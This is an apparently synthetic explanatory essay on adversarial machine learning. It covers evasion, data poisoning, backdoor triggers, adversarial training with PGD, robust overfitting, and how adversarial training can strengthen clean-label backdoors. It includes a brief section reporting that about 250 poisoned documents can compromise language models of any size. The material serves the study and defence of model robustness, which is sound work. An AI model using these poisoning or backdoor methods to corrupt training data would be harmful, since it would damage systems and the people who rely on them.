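# Training models to withstand evasion, poisoning and sampling error together

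## Three reasons a model does worse in use than in training

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. Developers fit its parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, to a set of labelled examples and then apply the classifier to new inputs, on which it usually does worse. One reason is statistical error, which arises because a finite training set represents future inputs imperfectly. The other two are forms of corruption. Somebody may have tampered with part of the training data (poisoning), or may alter the inputs to the finished model so that it errs (evasion).

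Most defences deal with one of these problems at a time. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, object that developers rarely know which kind of corruption, if any, their data contain, and that a model hardened against one kind can do badly under another. They propose a single training objective for all three, the holistic robust loss. Judging that proposal and its rivals requires exact definitions, which sometimes differ between papers.

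### One classifier, from data to use

The notation of Bennouna and colleagues can describe a classifier from data collection to use. One example is a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. An example z = (x, y) is an image x with its label y. The clean distribution D, which nobody observes directly, gives the probability of every possible example in the setting the model is meant for. The developers collect n examples drawn independently from D, but an attacker or an accident replaces up to a fraction α of them with arbitrary examples before the developers receive them. If n is 50,000 and α is 0.01, up to 500 examples may have been replaced. Dₙ represents the data the developers hold, with weight 1/n on each example, whether original or replaced.

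Training selects parameters θ using Dₙ. In use, the model receives new images drawn from D, but an adversary may first add a perturbation δ from a permitted set N to each image. A common choice of N is an "ℓ∞ ball", which lets each pixel value change by at most ε in either direction, with ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Changes this small are hard to see. D_test is the distribution of the perturbed images.

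The loss ℓ(θ, z) is a number that grows as the model's answer on z gets worse. Developers want a low average loss on D_test, but they can compute the average only on Dₙ. Sampling and poisoning make Dₙ differ from D, and evasion makes D_test differ from D.

### What counts as evasion, poisoning and statistical error

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks first by the stage at which they happen. Evasion happens at deployment, when the attacker modifies a test sample so that the trained model misclassifies it, often in a way a person wouldn't notice. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) defines this formally. Given a fixed model that labels an input x correctly, the attacker looks for a similar input that the model labels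 as any other class (an untargeted attack) or as one particular class t (a targeted attack).

The set N is one way to define "similar" precisely, but real attackers have no reason to stay inside it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing optimal perturbations.

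Poisoning happens during training. In data poisoning, the form that α measures, the adversary inserts or modifies some of the training samples. (The NIST taxonomy also includes "model poisoning", where the attacker controls the model's parameters.) Poisoning has wider consequences than evasion. A test-time attack works on a fixed model, but *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) stresses that poisoning changes the learning process, and so potentially every parameter and every later prediction. The attacker may want to ruin the model generally, which NIST calls an availability attack, or to change its answer on a few chosen inputs, which is targeted poisoning.

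In label flipping, the attacker can change only the labels of the training data. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives an example in which relabelling two training images of a handwritten 0 as 4 can make the classifier read a particular test image of a 0 as a 4. Degrading the model's overall performance this way is harder, and Vassilev and colleagues note that it may require poisoning a large percentage of the samples.

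In clean-label poisoning, conversely, the attacker controls training inputs but not their labels. This is realistic wherever the labels come from another source. For instance, a malware author can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, and antivirus signatures then supply the labels. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for minor changes to existing training samples whose labels remain correct. An audit that only checks labels against images would miss these changes.

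A backdoor is a poisoning attack built around a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. In BadNets, which NIST lists as the first such attack (2017), the attacker adds the patch to some training images and changes their labels to a target class. The trained model then assigns any image with the patch to that class. Chen and Liu say the attacker wants the model to keep its ordinary accuracy when the trigger is absent and to have a high attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. An attack can be both clean-label and a backdoor, because "clean-label" describes what the attacker can change and "backdoor" describes the attacker's goal. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples.

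Bennouna and colleagues define statistical error as the difference between the finite set of training points and the full data distribution. The NIST taxonomy leaves it out, along with other failures that occur without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022) gives accidental class imbalance as an example. Suppose that ships and trucks are equally common in the full distribution, but the sample contains more ships. Training will then allow extra mistakes on trucks if that means fewer on ships, which reduces error on the sample but increases it in use.

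### Ordinary training and adversarial training

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss on the sample:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ)

If the data are clean and θ is chosen without looking at them, this average is an unbiased estimate of the loss on D. But training searches for the θ with the lowest average, which favours parameters that happen to suit this sample, so the chosen model's training loss tends to understate its loss on D. ERM also gives poisoned examples the same weight as clean ones and never evaluates the loss at perturbed inputs.

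The last omission can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and reached 99.2% accuracy. A simple one-step attack that could change each pixel's value by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut its accuracy to 6.4%.

Their answer was to put the attacker inside the objective. Adversarial training (AT) replaces each example's loss with the highest loss that a permitted perturbation can reach from it, the inflated loss, and then minimises the average:

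minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ [ maximum over δ in N of ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

This is a min-max problem. The inner maximisation is the attack on a given model, and the outer minimisation is the search for a model whose loss stays low under attack. If the inflated loss is very small at an example, no perturbation in N can fool the model there.

Computing the inner maximum exactly is generally out of reach for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For the CIFAR-10 classifier, with ε = 8, their procedure for one training image goes like this:

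1. Start from a random point within the permitted distance of the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel by 2 in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project back into the permitted set, so that any pixel now more than 8 from its original value returns to the limit.
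5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until seven steps are complete.

With step size η and projection Π_N, each step replaces δ with Π_N(δ + η · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(θ, x + δ, y))). The training algorithm then updates θ on the perturbed images as usual, and computes a new perturbation each time it reuses an image. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact, because the gradient at the worst perturbation then gives a direction that lowers the outer objective. Neural networks meet neither condition exactly, but the adversarial loss on the training data still fell steadily in the experiments.

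Adversarial training (AT) greatly improved accuracy under attack but still left many errors. The CIFAR-10 network scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training and 87.3% after AT. The adversarially trained version scored 50.0% against a seven-step PGD attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. These figures are from 2017 and now matter mainly as the baseline that later methods tried to beat.

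The drop from 50.0% to 45.8% also shows a limit of measuring robustness with PGD. PGD finds a damaging perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one, so accuracy under PGD may be higher than accuracy against the worst case but never lower. Mądry and colleagues had evidence that the difference was small. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They conceded that the loss could still have isolated, much higher peaks that gradient methods do not find.

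AT changes the loss on each example but still weights every example equally, at 1/n. It has no mechanism for discounting or anticipating poisoned examples. It also has no mechanism for handling sampling error, which it makes worse through robust overfitting.

### Size, reach and the effect of more data

Evasion and poisoning differ in a way that matters for any attempt to treat them together. An evasion attack makes small changes but may affect every input. In the running example, the adversary can alter all the test images, each by at most 8 levels per pixel. Poisoning affects only some of the training data but can change it without limit. With α = 0.01, the adversary can replace up to 500 of the 50,000 training photographs with any data. Bennouna and Van Parys note that a data point with bounded noise still carries some information about the true distribution, while a wholly corrupted one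 may carry none.

The third difference, statistical error, decreases as the sample grows. For a fixed model and independent clean samples, the gap between the average loss on the sample and the average loss on D shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as much data roughly halves it. Enough data from the same sources makes this error negligible, but it doesn't change ε or α, so both kinds of corruption remain.

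Measuring poison as a fraction has a weakness, though, because there is good evidence that an attacker does not need more poison to corrupt a language model trained on a larger dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports training models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets that grew with model size. About 250 poisoned documents compromised all of them to a similar degree, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The fraction the attacker needed therefore fell as the dataset grew. A guarantee for a given α still holds, but a small α does not mean that the threat is small.

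### Cases that strain the definitions

Sources differ on how to classify slight noise in every training image, perhaps from a cheap camera. Bennouna and colleagues count it as evasion, which they describe as including small perturbations of training as well as test instances. Bennouna and Van Parys had earlier treated noise as a separate category and remarked that it is called data poisoning in adversarial machine learning. Under the NIST scheme, noise in training data is poisoning only if it is deliberate, and accidental noise is out of scope.

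Corruption is better named by when it occurs, because timing determines whether it can affect the parameters. The noisy training set is therefore a case of training-time corruption rather than evasion. The noise touches every point, so α = 1, and a bound for α = 1 is useless. But the noise is slight when measured by N. A method that treats N as the permitted distance between a training image and its counterpart in use can handle noise in both, provided N is large enough for the sum. For example, if the noise is up to 2 in training and up to 8 in use, N must allow a distance of 10.

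NIST defines poisoning as the act of an adversary, so an honest labelling mistake does not qualify. Bennouna and colleagues count such mistakes anyway, which is right for a worst-case guarantee, because a bound that holds when any fraction α of the data is replaced holds whatever the cause. Honest mistakes then count towards α, so if annotators mislabel 1% of the images, a defence rated for α = 0.01 does not cover any further changes by an attacker. In experiments, the cause matters a great deal, because random mistakes scatter across the dataset, while an attacker picks the examples that do most harm, like the two relabelled zeros above. Good results under random label noise are therefore weak evidence of resistance to label flips chosen by an attacker.

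Backdoors fit the scheme least well. Vassilev and colleagues call them the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data, although they add that an attacker who controls the source code can also install one. The training-time part of the attack fits within α. The test-time part resembles evasion, but the attacker chooses the trigger before training and trains the model to respond to it, whereas an evasion attacker searches for weaknesses that already exist. The trigger also need not lie in N. A white square in the corner of a dark photograph changes some pixels by far more than 8, so a guarantee for the usual N does not cover it. A bound on the loss over untriggered images can hold for a backdoored model and still fail to reveal the backdoor, because the attacker designs the model to behave normally on those images.

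### Coincident and coordinated threats

A combined threat model states which of the three sources are present, how strong each is, and whether one adversary coordinates them. If the CIFAR-10 developers get their labels from careless annotators and an unrelated attacker later perturbs the test images, the threat is uncoordinated, because nobody chose the bad labels with the later perturbations in mind. In a backdoor attack, the standard example of a coordinated threat, one adversary corrupts the training data so that a planned change to the test inputs will work.

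Let P be a training set that the poisoning limit allows, and θ(P) the parameters that training produces from it. Whether the threats are coordinated or merely coincide, the test-time attacker may study θ(P) and choose the worst perturbation in N. A coordinated adversary also chooses P to maximize the loss under that perturbation. When the threats merely coincide, P comes from a process with no such aim, so under the same limits the damage can be at most as great. A guarantee against the coordinated adversary therefore also covers the coincident case. An experiment that combines random label flips with a PGD attack tests only the coincident case, and its results may look much better than those under a coordinated attack.

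Statistical error occurs without an adversary, but one who coordinates poisoning and evasion can exploit it, for example by concentrating poisoned examples in a class with few clean ones. The adversary's powers still need separate limits. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) models an adversary who corrupts training and test samples together, with separate bounds on the number of corrupted training examples, the size of the changes to their features and labels, and the change to the test input. Several earlier, narrower threat models are special cases of this one.

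## Why adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training

Adversarial training (AT) defends against evasion but makes statistical error worse. A network trained this way usually resists attacks on its training images far better than attacks on new images. The gap can also widen as training continues, until error under attack on new images starts to rise, which is called robust overfitting. This happens even when all the training data are clean (α = 0), as they are in everything that follows.

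### Error under attack that rises during training

Developers often train large ordinary networks for as long as they can, because test error tends to keep falling even after the network fits every training example. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that adversarial training breaks this pattern. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with ε = 8 and a ten-step PGD attack. They sharply reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, after 100 and 150 epochs (passes through the training data). Shortly after the first reduction, the network misclassified 43.2% of the attacked test images. By the end of training it misclassified 51.4%, although its error on attacked training images had kept falling.

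The same thing happened on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes):

| Dataset | ε (out of 255) | Lowest test error under attack | Test error under attack at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN | 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

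The final ImageNet figure is noisy, varying by about 9 points over the last five epochs, but the rise is much larger than that.

This finding changed how researchers interpreted earlier progress. TRADES, a variant of AT that balances accuracy on clean and attacked images, had a reported error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which looked like a large improvement on plain AT. Most of that apparent improvement came from stopping training early. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its error rose to 50.6%, while plain AT, stopped at its best point and tested with the same architecture and attack, reached 42.3%.

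Changing the learning-rate schedule did not remove the problem. Smoother schedules gave smoother error curves, but these still turned upwards, and their best results were worse. Wider networks had lower error both at their best and at the end of training, but the gap between the two remained large. Robust overfitting also affects multi-step PGD training, so it differs from "catastrophic overfitting", which De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2025) describe in *On Using Certified Training Towards Empirical Robustness* as a failure of AT that uses single-step attacks.

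### How much more data robust learning can need

One possible cause is that the usual training sets are too small. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fit the attacked training images completely but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. It scored about 87% on clean test images, so it had learned the ordinary task reasonably well.

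To see how much data robustness requires, they analysed a much simpler problem. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x made of d numbers:

x = y · θ* + σ · g

Here θ* is a fixed point unknown to the learner, and g is noise whose coordinates are independent standard normal values. Inputs labelled +1 therefore scatter around θ*, and inputs labelled −1 around −θ*. The length of θ* is √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise level σ is a constant times d^(1/4), so in high dimensions each coordinate is mostly noise, but there are many coordinates to combine.

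A single example is enough to learn the ordinary task. The learner multiplies the example's input by its label to get a vector w, and labels each new input by the sign of its inner product with w. With high probability, this classifier errs on at most 1% of new inputs.

Robustness takes more examples. Suppose that an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, and that w is now the average of yᵢxᵢ over n examples. For ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, error under attack is at most 1%, again with high probability, if n is at least a constant times

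ε² √d

Noise in w mostly cancels out on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can line up every change with it. A rough calculation shows how large n must be to prevent this attack from succeeding. The inner product of w with a typical new input is about d in the direction of the correct label. The attacker can reduce it by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. When n is small, those coordinates are mostly noise of size σ/√n, so their sum is about d · d^(1/4)/√n. The attack fails if ε · d^(5/4)/√n is less than d, so n must exceed ε²√d.

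A better learning algorithm cannot remove the need for extra examples. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected error under attack of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is close to chance. In the proof, m is the best estimate of θ* from n examples. Given those examples, new positive inputs are distributed around m, and negative ones are distributed in the same way around −m. When n is small, every coordinate of m is likely to be smaller than ε. The attacker can then subtract m from the positive inputs and add it to the negative ones, which makes the two distributions identical, so no classifier can separate them.

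Doubling ε quadruples the number of examples needed for robust learning, but the number also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 before the attack. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for robust learning. This probably explains part of the early success on MNIST, whose images are almost black and white. Adding a similar thresholding layer to a network greatly reduced the number of examples needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

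Experiments on real images are consistent with the Gaussian model. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, accuracy on clean images levelled off with significantly fewer examples than accuracy under attack. A shortage of data thus explains why adversarial training leaves a large gap between training and test error, but not why test error rises with further passes through the same data.

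### Splitting the overfitting gap in two

Bennouna and colleagues asked what AT adds to the overfitting that ordinary training already causes. Their theorem splits the AT overfitting gap, the difference between a model's expected loss on attacked new data and on its attacked training data, into two parts:

AT gap = ERM gap on adversarial data + adversary shift

The "ERM gap on adversarial data" is the overfitting that would result from ordinary training on a fixed dataset of examples that an attacker had already perturbed. The "adversary shift" is the additional loss, never negative, that arises because the attacker chooses new perturbations at test time against the particular model in use.

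The proof needs some notation. Let A and B be two independent samples of n examples from D. AT on A gives the model θ_A, and AT on B gives θ_B. For any sample S and model θ, let S[θ] be the sample after an attacker has moved each example to the permitted perturbation that is worst for θ. (If several perturbations are equally bad, the attacker may divide the example's weight among them.) L(θ, S) is the average loss of θ on S. The proof then has five steps:

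1. The model θ_A does not depend on B, so B can stand in for new data. The average of L(θ_A, B[θ_A]) over all possible samples is the expected loss on attacked new data.
2. A and B come from the same distribution, so the training losses L(θ_A, A[θ_A]) and L(θ_B, B[θ_B]) have the same average. The AT gap is therefore the average of L(θ_A, B[θ_A]) − L(θ_B, B[θ_B]).
3. Subtracting and adding L(θ_A, B[θ_B]), the loss of A's model on perturbations designed against B's model, splits the gap into the average of [L(θ_A, B[θ_A]) − L(θ_A, B[θ_B])] plus the average of [L(θ_A, B[θ_B]) − L(θ_B, B[θ_B])].
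4. The first bracket is the adversary shift. B[θ_A] is by definition the worst perturbation of B for θ_A, so B[θ_B] cannot give θ_A a higher loss. The bracket is therefore zero or positive.
5. For the second bracket, treat A[θ_A] and B[θ_B] as fixed datasets, and assume that ordinary training on them would also produce θ_A and θ_B. The bracket then compares two ordinarily trained models on B[θ_B], one trained on that dataset and the other on an independent one. Its average is the ERM gap on adversarial data.

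A toy example shows both parts of the gap. Suppose a model is a single number θ, its loss on an example z is (θ − z)², and an attacker can move z by up to 1. Sample A contains only the number 3, and sample B only the number 5, so θ_A = 3 and θ_B = 5. Each model has a loss of 1 under attack on its own training data. On B, the worst attack against θ_A moves 5 to 6, for a loss of 9, so the gap is 9 − 1 = 8. An attacker preparing for θ_B would split the weight evenly between 4 and 6, which are equally bad for θ_B. On those, θ_A has an average loss of (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The ERM part is therefore 5 − 1 = 4, and the adversary shift is 9 − 5 = 4. Without an attacker, the gap would be (3 − 5)² = 4, so AT doubles it here. If the attacker can move z by up to ε, the shift is 2ε times the distance between the two examples.

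Bennouna and colleagues interpret a large shift as a sign that the model has adapted too closely to the training perturbations. If they are right, the theorem would explain why adversarial training can overfit badly on a dataset where ordinary training does not.

### Whether the theorem applies to neural networks

Step 5 assumes a saddle-point condition, meaning that the attacker cannot do more damage to the model and no other model can do better on the attacker's current perturbations. This holds for convex losses, where the loss surface has a single valley, as in logistic regression. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and nobody has shown that the condition holds for them. Bennouna and colleagues acknowledge this and cite work suggesting that the condition may hold approximately.

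Steps 1 to 4 do not use the condition, so the shift is still zero or positive without it. The whole gap is also zero or positive, provided that AT finds the model with the lowest loss under attack on its own sample. But the second bracket is no longer an ERM gap, and it could be negative if a model trained on A happened to do better than θ_B on the frozen perturbations in B[θ_B]. The conclusion that AT overfits at least as much as ordinary training on adversarial data would then fail.

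Even with the condition, I would treat the theorem as describing a plausible mechanism for neural networks rather than proving that this is what happens in them. It compares AT with ordinary training on *perturbed* data, whereas the experiments compare it with ordinary training on clean data. The two ERM gaps are equal in the toy example, but the theorem doesn't require them to be. The theorem also describes models that have already reached the minimum of the training objective. Robust overfitting is a change during training, so the theorem can at most explain why the end point is bad. It also gives no estimate of how large the shift is for a real network.

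### Perturbed images that keep their old labels

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) offer a rival explanation in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*. They argue that AT makes some labels wrong because it perturbs images but keeps their original labels. Suppose perturbations change 100 similar photographs of cats so much that careful annotators would now call ten of them dogs. AT still labels all 100 as cats, so 10% of the labels are wrong even though nobody has tampered with the data. A network that trains for long enough memorises these errors.

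Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the share of wrong labels. With high probability, it is at least

(ε/2) · (1 − q) · (h/K) − (ε²/4) · H − s

Here q measures data quality as the average probability that an image truly belongs to its labelled class, and it equals 1 if no image is ambiguous. K is the steepest rate at which that probability changes near an image, h and H are its smallest and largest curvature there, and s is a sampling term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For small ε, the bound rises with the perturbation size and the ambiguity of the data. For large ε, the negative term dominates and the bound becomes uninformative. The theorem assumes an ideal attacker who knows the true label probabilities, although a second version covers trained networks with extra error terms.

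The experiments are more persuasive than the bound. Dong and colleagues perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using attacks on an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on the fixed images in the ordinary way. With ε = 16, the new network clearly overfitted. It did not overfit when trained on the original images or on images with random Gaussian noise of size 80, which is much larger but does not push an image towards another class. Overfitting during adversarial training also weakened when the training set contained only images that a group of models classified with high confidence.

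They then tried to repair the labels by training a new network on a mixture of the original label and the class probabilities from an already trained robust network. They chose the mixture that best predicted labels on attacked validation images. On CIFAR-10, they measured accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that is usually harder to withstand than PGD alone. Accuracy fell from a peak of 47.4% to 41.4% at the end of training without the repair, and from 49.1% to 48.8% with it. On CIFAR-100, the repair reduced the fall from 5.0 points to 0.1.

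The label-noise account also predicts that, during very long adversarial training, test error under attack can fall, rise and then fall again. This pattern, called epoch-wise double descent, can occur in ordinary training with many wrong labels. Dong and colleagues observed the second fall after about 1,000 epochs in a fairly large network, although Rice and colleagues had concluded that robust overfitting was a separate phenomenon. A medium-sized network showed only the fall and rise, and a small one improved throughout, as in ordinary training with noisy labels.

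### What separates the two accounts

Both accounts predict that overfitting worsens as ε grows, because larger perturbations change the true label more often and give the attacker more room to adapt. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports much milder overfitting on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 than at larger values, which is consistent with both accounts and so doesn't favor either.

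The fixed-dataset experiment is more informative. Ordinary training on frozen perturbations has no adversary shift, because no attacker responds to the model. The network still overfitted, so the shift is not necessary for overfitting on adversarial images. This is consistent with the theorem, because the ERM gap on adversarial data remains. Wrong labels are a natural reason for that gap to be large, so the two accounts may describe different parts of the same total. But the experiment used twice the usual ε and a tenth of the usual data, so it does not show how the total divides in standard AT.

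The other experiments favour label noise, with some reservations. Bennouna's theorem makes no prediction about ambiguous images, while the label-noise account correctly predicts that removing them helps. But confidently classified images are also easier to learn, which could reduce overfitting for other reasons. Label repair is similarly hard to interpret, because training on probabilities instead of hard labels discourages overconfidence whether or not the labels were wrong. The mixture chosen to match the true labels also reduced overfitting the most, and a standard fixed mixture left a fall of 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, which partly answers this objection. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) showed that wrong labels can do this kind of damage, using deliberately planted ones. Memorising them raised error under attack much faster than ordinary test error.

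There is also direct evidence that attacks change what an image shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 test images that AutoAttack had perturbed to fool a highly robust network. From this small study, the researchers estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images, even at ε = 8. Attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share in early AT is probably lower. Still, the result supports the premise of Dong and colleagues without relying on their theorem.

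I think label noise has the better evidence as a cause of robust overfitting, though neither account is complete. A related decline can occur in ordinary training, which has no adversarial perturbations and so no labels copied onto them. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that the early layers of ImageNet networks become less stable under blur, noise and similar corruptions as training continues. Freezing those layers early raised accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 42.5%. Research on adversarial robustness has not settled on one explanation, and the overview in *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists others based on the stability of training and the complexity of the function a robust network must represent.

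### Stopping early, flattening the loss and adding data

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and kept the version of the network that did best on them under attack. Its test error was 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% they could have reached by using the test set to choose. Several standard remedies did worse when training ran to the end, including penalties on large weights (53.0% and 55.2%), masking part of each image (48.8%) and blending pairs of images (49.1%). However, early stopping can lower accuracy on clean images, which often peaks later. In Dong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run without label repair, clean accuracy was 82.7% when robustness peaked and 84.9% at the end of training.

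Another approach is to change the training objective. Adversarial weight perturbation, from 2020, perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs, which favours parameters whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. A network trained this way scores 60.0% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The holistic robust loss instead accounts for sampling error directly, and it reduced the rise in error to 1.8 points when Bennouna and colleagues repeated the Rice experiment.

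More data has helped most. Rice and colleagues cut the best error to 40.2% by adding 500,000 photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier. This was the only method they tested that clearly improved on early stopping, but error fluctuated so much between epochs that training with the extra data still needed early stopping to work well.

Researchers now usually generate the extra images with diffusion models, which learn to make realistic images by removing noise. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call this arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far. For AT without synthetic images, they list an AutoAttack accuracy of 55.3% on CIFAR-10. With a million synthetic images, a network of similar design reached 63.4%, and with 20 million and longer training it reached 67.3%. Their own best model, which used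 50 million images, a different architecture and an extra training signal from the diffusion model, reached 72.0%.

These gains do not contradict the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, which concerns a particular Gaussian problem, even though the diffusion model behind the images learned only from CIFAR-10. Apart from what its designers built into the method, the model's output cannot contain information about D that was absent from the original 50,000 photographs, so the gains show that plain AT was not extracting all the useful information in CIFAR-10. On the label-noise account, synthetic images may help because perturbing them produces fewer wrong labels. Huang and colleagues note that they tend to be easier to classify than real ones, so they may also be less ambiguous.

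Robust overfitting therefore depends heavily on the amount of data. The 2025 cross-class study still found it on CIFAR-10 without synthetic images. Huang and colleagues report that, with a million synthetic images, doubling the length of training raised accuracy from 63.4% to 64.0%. This suggests that the problem had become small, although the figures would not show a late decline if both came from the best point in training. In their main scaling experiments, Bartoldson and colleagues trained the network on almost every synthetic image only once, which left little opportunity to memorise individual examples. The width experiments of Rice and colleagues showed that larger networks alone do not eliminate robust overfitting.

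Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula for how the loss under attack depends on the number of parameters m and the number of training images n:

loss = c₁/m^a + c₂/n^b + c₃

The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but c₃ stays the same. Better synthetic images reduce c₂ and c₃. The study's best network trained on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. The formula predicts a ceiling of about 90%, close to the study's estimate of human performance, which is below 100% because attacks make some images genuinely misleading. Reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the best network.

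The record has risen only slightly since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench for ε = 8. The most robust scored 75.3% under attack and 93.6% on clean images, about six points below the best ordinary model's 99.5% on clean images.

More training data seems to help much less without AT. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) tested 36 vision models, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, against corruptions, masks and other attacks that do not use the model's gradients. Ten times as much data reduced attack success by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times larger reduced it by 13.4%. PGD is a much stronger attack than these, so the figures are weak evidence about worst-case evasion, but they give no reason to expect that large datasets will make AT unnecessary.

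## Whether adversarial training makes backdoors easier to plant

Adversarial training (AT) can overfit badly even on clean data. On poisoned data, it can also make some backdoors easier to plant. This is surprising, because AT trains a network to keep its answer when somebody alters the image, and a trigger is an alteration. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found that AT made their backdoor far more successful on all three datasets they tried. Later experiments have narrowed this claim but not overturned it.

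### A weak backdoor that adversarial training strengthened

Weng and colleagues trained pairs of networks on poisoned data, one with standard training and the other with AT. The trigger was a sticker in the bottom-right corner, 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. In this clean-label attack, they put the sticker on 5% of the training examples, all from the target class. For AT, they used ε = 0.3 on MNIST (on a scale from 0 to 1) and ε = 8 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

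| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | AT | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | AT | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | AT | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The most striking result was on ImageNet, where a backdoor that hardly worked after ordinary training fooled the adversarially trained network about two-thirds of the time. The researchers deliberately used a weak attack. Stronger clean-label attacks use a second network to make the trigger easier to learn, but the researchers left this step out so that it would not interfere with adversarial training.

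The effect also appeared with less conspicuous triggers and less poison. On CIFAR-10, AT raised the success of a single-pixel trigger from 31.1% to 69.8%. With the original sticker on only 1% of the training images, success rose from 15.2% to 88.9%. Placing the sticker in a random corner made little difference to the adversarially trained network, on which the attack still succeeded 95.1% of the time. Interval bound propagation, an alternative to PGD that trains a network by minimizing a proven upper bound on its loss, also raised backdoor success on MNIST, from 36.3% to 92.4%.

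### Why a robust network would learn the sticker

Weng and colleagues attribute the effect to the features each kind of network uses. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the class well but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. An ordinary network uses these patterns. AT makes them unreliable, so the network depends more on features that survive perturbation, such as the shapes of objects. A sticker also survives, because an attacker limited to changes of 8 per pixel can hardly weaken it, and it predicts the target class perfectly in the poisoned data. The researchers support this explanation with maps of the pixels that most affect each network's prediction. The adversarially trained network's map follows the object more closely and also highlights the sticker.

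The effect probably depends on the clean-label design. A poisoned photograph of a ship still looks like a ship, so an ordinary network can classify it correctly without using the sticker. Once adversarial training has removed many of the other clues, the sticker becomes more useful for classification. In a dirty-label attack, where the attacker puts the sticker on a cat and labels it a ship, the network has to learn the sticker to fit the example. Ordinary training already gives this attack a success rate near 100%, so adversarial training can barely raise it.

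This explanation also fits one of Weng and colleagues' triggers that they class as a non-robust feature because people hardly notice it. The trigger sets the blue channel to zero in a small region, and AT raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. Zeroing the blue channel can change a value by far more than 8, so the trigger is robust in the sense relevant to AT.

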